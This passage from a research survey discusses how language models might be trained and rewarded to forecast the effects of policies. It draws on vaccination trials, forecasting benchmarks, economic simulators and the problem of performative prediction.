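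The bigger limitation is that predicting who has a pension is different from predicting how a new rule would change enrolment. The prompt includes each worker's contribution history, and someone who has paid in for 14 years without a break is probably still paying. A model can do well by using this pattern without being able to predict what a higher subsidy would do. Li and colleagues leave systematic forecasts of policy changes to future work.

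### Vaccination in Ghana and Sweden

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, December 2026) tested this difference directly, using two completed trials that had tried to raise covid vaccination. In Sweden, one group received 200 kronor for getting a first dose. In rural Ghana, some villages received a health message and others a low or high cash incentive. Official records showed who was vaccinated.

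The researchers fine-tuned three versions of each of four downloadable models. They trained one version on 87,680 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys, another on a pilot sample containing a fifth of the trial, and the third on both. Each version then predicted the chance that each person in a separate part of the trial would get vaccinated. The estimated treatment effect was the average prediction for a treated group minus the average for the untreated group.

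Here are the typical errors in those estimates, in percentage points, alongside two forecasts that need no language model:

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Models trained on other studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Models trained on both | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |

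The models trained on other studies estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, when the actual figure was 4.7. Poor training data may partly explain these errors. The data included only two cash incentives with a record of what people actually did. One had raised vaccination by a single point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14.

The models trained on the pilot mostly copied it, including its chance results. Their predictions looked much better after training, and most of the predicted vaccination rates were as close to the real ones as random variation would allow. In Ghana, the models learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates, which was little help in predicting rates in other villages.

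The models may have learned something about the treatments that the study couldn't detect. Chance could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so even a perfect model of cash incentives might have looked no better than one that always predicted no effect. The models were also fairly small. Still, when Batistoni and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary regressions fitted to the same data, a fine-tuned model was clearly more accurate in only one of 72 comparisons.

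### Choosing a training target

Training a model to predict individual outcomes only weakly rewards learning treatment effects. Suppose people have a 50% chance of getting vaccinated, and the training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 or 0). Even a correct forecast of 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. Missing a 5-percentage-point treatment effect entirely adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the average penalty for treated people. Learning who tends to get vaccinated anyway can reduce the penalty far more.

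Making simulated answers more realistic can make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. Adding answers from similar respondents to the prompt brought the simulated answers closest to people's real ones in all three models, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For climate-friendly actions, one model's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Telling the models to reason from people's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation made the answers more realistic in some cases and less in others, but it reduced the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations.

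For example, suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 45%. A simulation that predicts 20% without the message and 25% with it gets the effect exactly right, even though both levels are 20 points too low. A simulation that predicts 42% and 41% is much closer on both levels but wrongly predicts that the message lowers support.

Developers should therefore train and select advisers on how well they predict the difference a policy makes. A training question might ask how many percentage points a payment will add to vaccination, with the answer taken from a large trial. Answers to questions about feedbacks have to come from studies that could detect them, such as the French job placement experiment, which varied the share of job seekers treated in each area. The effect also has to be measured precisely. In Ghana, the pilot suggested that the high cash payment reduced vaccination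 by 6.9 points, while the rest of the trial showed an increase of 11.2. A model trained on the pilot's figure would wrongly learn that the payment lowers vaccination.

Few such studies exist. Lee and colleagues built EconCausal as a test, but its findings could also serve as training examples. It records the direction of each effect but not its size, so a model trained on it could learn that insulation saves gas without learning how much of that saving is lost when people heat their homes more.

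Training on outcomes may still help somewhat. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to predict what American households would earn, spend and expect. Together, fine-tuning the model and averaging 16 of its predictions cut its error on numerical questions by 24%. The improvement carried over to questions about policies and shocks left out of training, such as how much households spent after the 2008 stimulus payments.

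This is the best evidence that such training can transfer to new policies. However, most of the answers record what a household did after the event, not how much of that the event caused. If spending was already rising, a model could predict it well without any information about the stimulus. Similarly, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments improved the match with people's answers in new studies by 26%, but Li and Ji's results suggest that a closer match doesn't guarantee better estimates of effects.

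### Learning from resolved forecasts

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For forecasts, the program compares the answers with what happened. The score should reward honest probabilities, as squared error does. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing, a forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30, so exaggerating confidence worsens the model's score.

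This works for news events. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched news articles published before each forecast date and was scored after the event. On 230 later events, it picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and its squared error fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have produced an error of 0.771. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) cut another model's squared error by 27%, enough to beat a model seven times its size. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small model to match or beat OpenAI's o1 on prediction-market questions.

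The choice of reward can affect how reliable an adviser's probabilities are. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about 52,000 questions made from news articles and found that rewarding only correct answers made the model's stated confidence less reliable. Ye and colleagues found that a common way of rescaling rewards made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. An adviser trained that way might predict the right direction but be far too confident in it.

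None of these four projects appears to train models on the effects of policies. Their questions are about what will happen, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and Chandak and colleagues removed every question with a numerical answer. Forecasters can check in 2030 whether a new road is congested, but not how much of the congestion the new lanes caused, because nobody will see the same city without them.

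The closest work on policy uses surveys. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave the best overall results in simulating how Dutch social housing tenants respond to proposed energy renovations. But a tenant's opinion of a renovation doesn't show how much they will turn up the heating afterwards.

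Developers could instead use forecasts of registered trials, as Vivalt did to test models. But Vivalt found only a few dozen suitable papers, and most trials measure only partial effects. Training only on results that arrive within a year would also miss slow feedbacks. It would cover drivers changing their routes but not families moving to the suburbs.

### Calculators and simulations

An adviser doesn't need to do every calculation itself. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models correctly calculated fewer than a third of its simplified American tax returns. Newer models are better, but ordinary software has calculated returns reliably for years. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* describes a test of 35 questions about American census data. Without access to the data, the models often made errors large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusions.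 They did much better when they could write and run code.

An adviser could use the induced travel calculator, which is based on data from real roads, to forecast how much driving new highway lanes in California would add. Using a tested calculator is probably the best approach wherever one exists, because an official can check the inputs and researchers can update the formula without retraining the model.

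But a calculator includes only the feedbacks its builders chose. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) describes several ways to forecast a benefit reform. The simplest model calculates how the reform would change incomes if nobody changed how much they worked. A model with elasticities lets people respond in a few specified ways. A life-cycle model, which follows people's decisions about work over many years, allows more responses and will probably predict a larger effect on employment. An adviser that picked the simplest model could do the arithmetic correctly and still miss the reform's main drawback.

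The problem is worse if a model trains inside a simulation, because it may carry the simulation's gaps into questions it answers without the simulation. In *LLM Economist* (2025), an AI planner sets taxes for 100 simulated people whose skills never change. A model trained there could learn that people work less when taxes rise, but however long it trained, it couldn't learn that some people stop learning the skills for better-paid jobs.

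Using several simulations may reduce this risk. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connected a language model to six models of the economy. Each turn, the language model chooses a policy action, such as changing interest rates, and receives a reward based on how close inflation, output or other measures are to their targets. They plan to train it in some of the economic models and test it in others. They hadn't reported training results by October 2026, and they warn that this approach can't correct errors in the economic models themselves.

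Trying some actions by hand revealed a problem with the reward. In a simulated recession, a small interest rate cut raised the short-term penalty from 216 to 219, and a larger cut raised it to 248. The benefits of a cut can take several quarters to appear, while its costs count immediately. A model trained on that penalty might learn to do nothing, even in a simulation that represents the delayed benefits correctly.

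### Rewards that encourage false alarms

If training gives an adviser a point for each real feedback it names and deducts nothing for false alarms, the adviser should name every feedback it can think of. Deducting c points for each false alarm changes this. If a feedback has probability p of being large enough to matter, the expected reward for warning about it is

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a deduction of one point, the adviser should warn when p is above 50%. With a quarter of a point, it should warn above 20%. Developers can choose c to reflect how costly a false alarm is compared with a missed feedback.

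In Shu's benchmark, the best number of risks to name depends on the scoring rule. If only the share of important risks found counted, Shu's simulator would do best by naming all seven risks every time. Shu also reports a score that combines that share with the share of warnings that are correct. On this combined score, naming all seven risks gets 0.53, naming the top three gets 0.66 and naming the top two gets 0.67.

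Better still, developers could reward the adviser for accurately forecasting the feedback fraction, f. It would have to forecast a value close to zero for refrigerators and a much higher one for a jammed motorway, and it would earn nothing for a long list of possible feedbacks. This is only possible where someone has measured f, so in other cases developers would probably have to penalise false alarms instead.

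### When people follow the advice

Good advice can also distort the data for the next round of training. Suppose an adviser warns that a new lane will fill with traffic, so the city charges a toll and the lane stays clear. The warning was useful, but the traffic data make it look wrong. Juan Perdomo and co-authors call it performative prediction when a prediction changes the outcome it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a model's predictions influence the world and developers retrain the model on the changed data.

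For a numerical example, suppose drivers would cancel 60% of the time saved by a new lane without a toll, so f is 0.6. The city sets higher tolls when the adviser forecasts more induced traffic, and the tolls reduce f to 0.6 minus half the forecast. After each project, the developers retrain the adviser to predict the latest result:

| Project | Adviser's forecast of f | Measured f |
|---|---|---|
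| First | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The forecast eventually matches the data perfectly. But if the city asks what would happen without a toll, the adviser will say 0.4 when the correct answer is still 0.6, and the city may decide it doesn't need the toll.

Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose the city charges a fixed toll only when the forecast is above 0.5, and the toll cuts f to 0.2. Then f will be 0.2 after any forecast above 0.5 and 0.6 after any other. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such reactions made economic forecasts inherently unreliable. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the later reply that an accurate forecast exists if outcomes change smoothly with the forecast. They do in the table, but not with the fixed toll.

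Developers can reduce the problem by recording what officials did after receiving the advice and training the adviser to give separate forecasts for new lanes with and without tolls. That helps only if the city sometimes builds lanes without tolls. Evidence is also missing when officials reject a policy because of a warning, since nobody learns whether the warning was correct. If an adviser wrongly forecasts that job coaching will backfire, officials could reject every coaching scheme, leaving no evidence to correct the forecast. Officials could avoid this by running small trials of some rejected policies, chosen at random, with enough variation between areas to measure the feedback. Developers could also score the adviser's forecasts of trial results, keeping them hidden from the people running each trial until the results are in.
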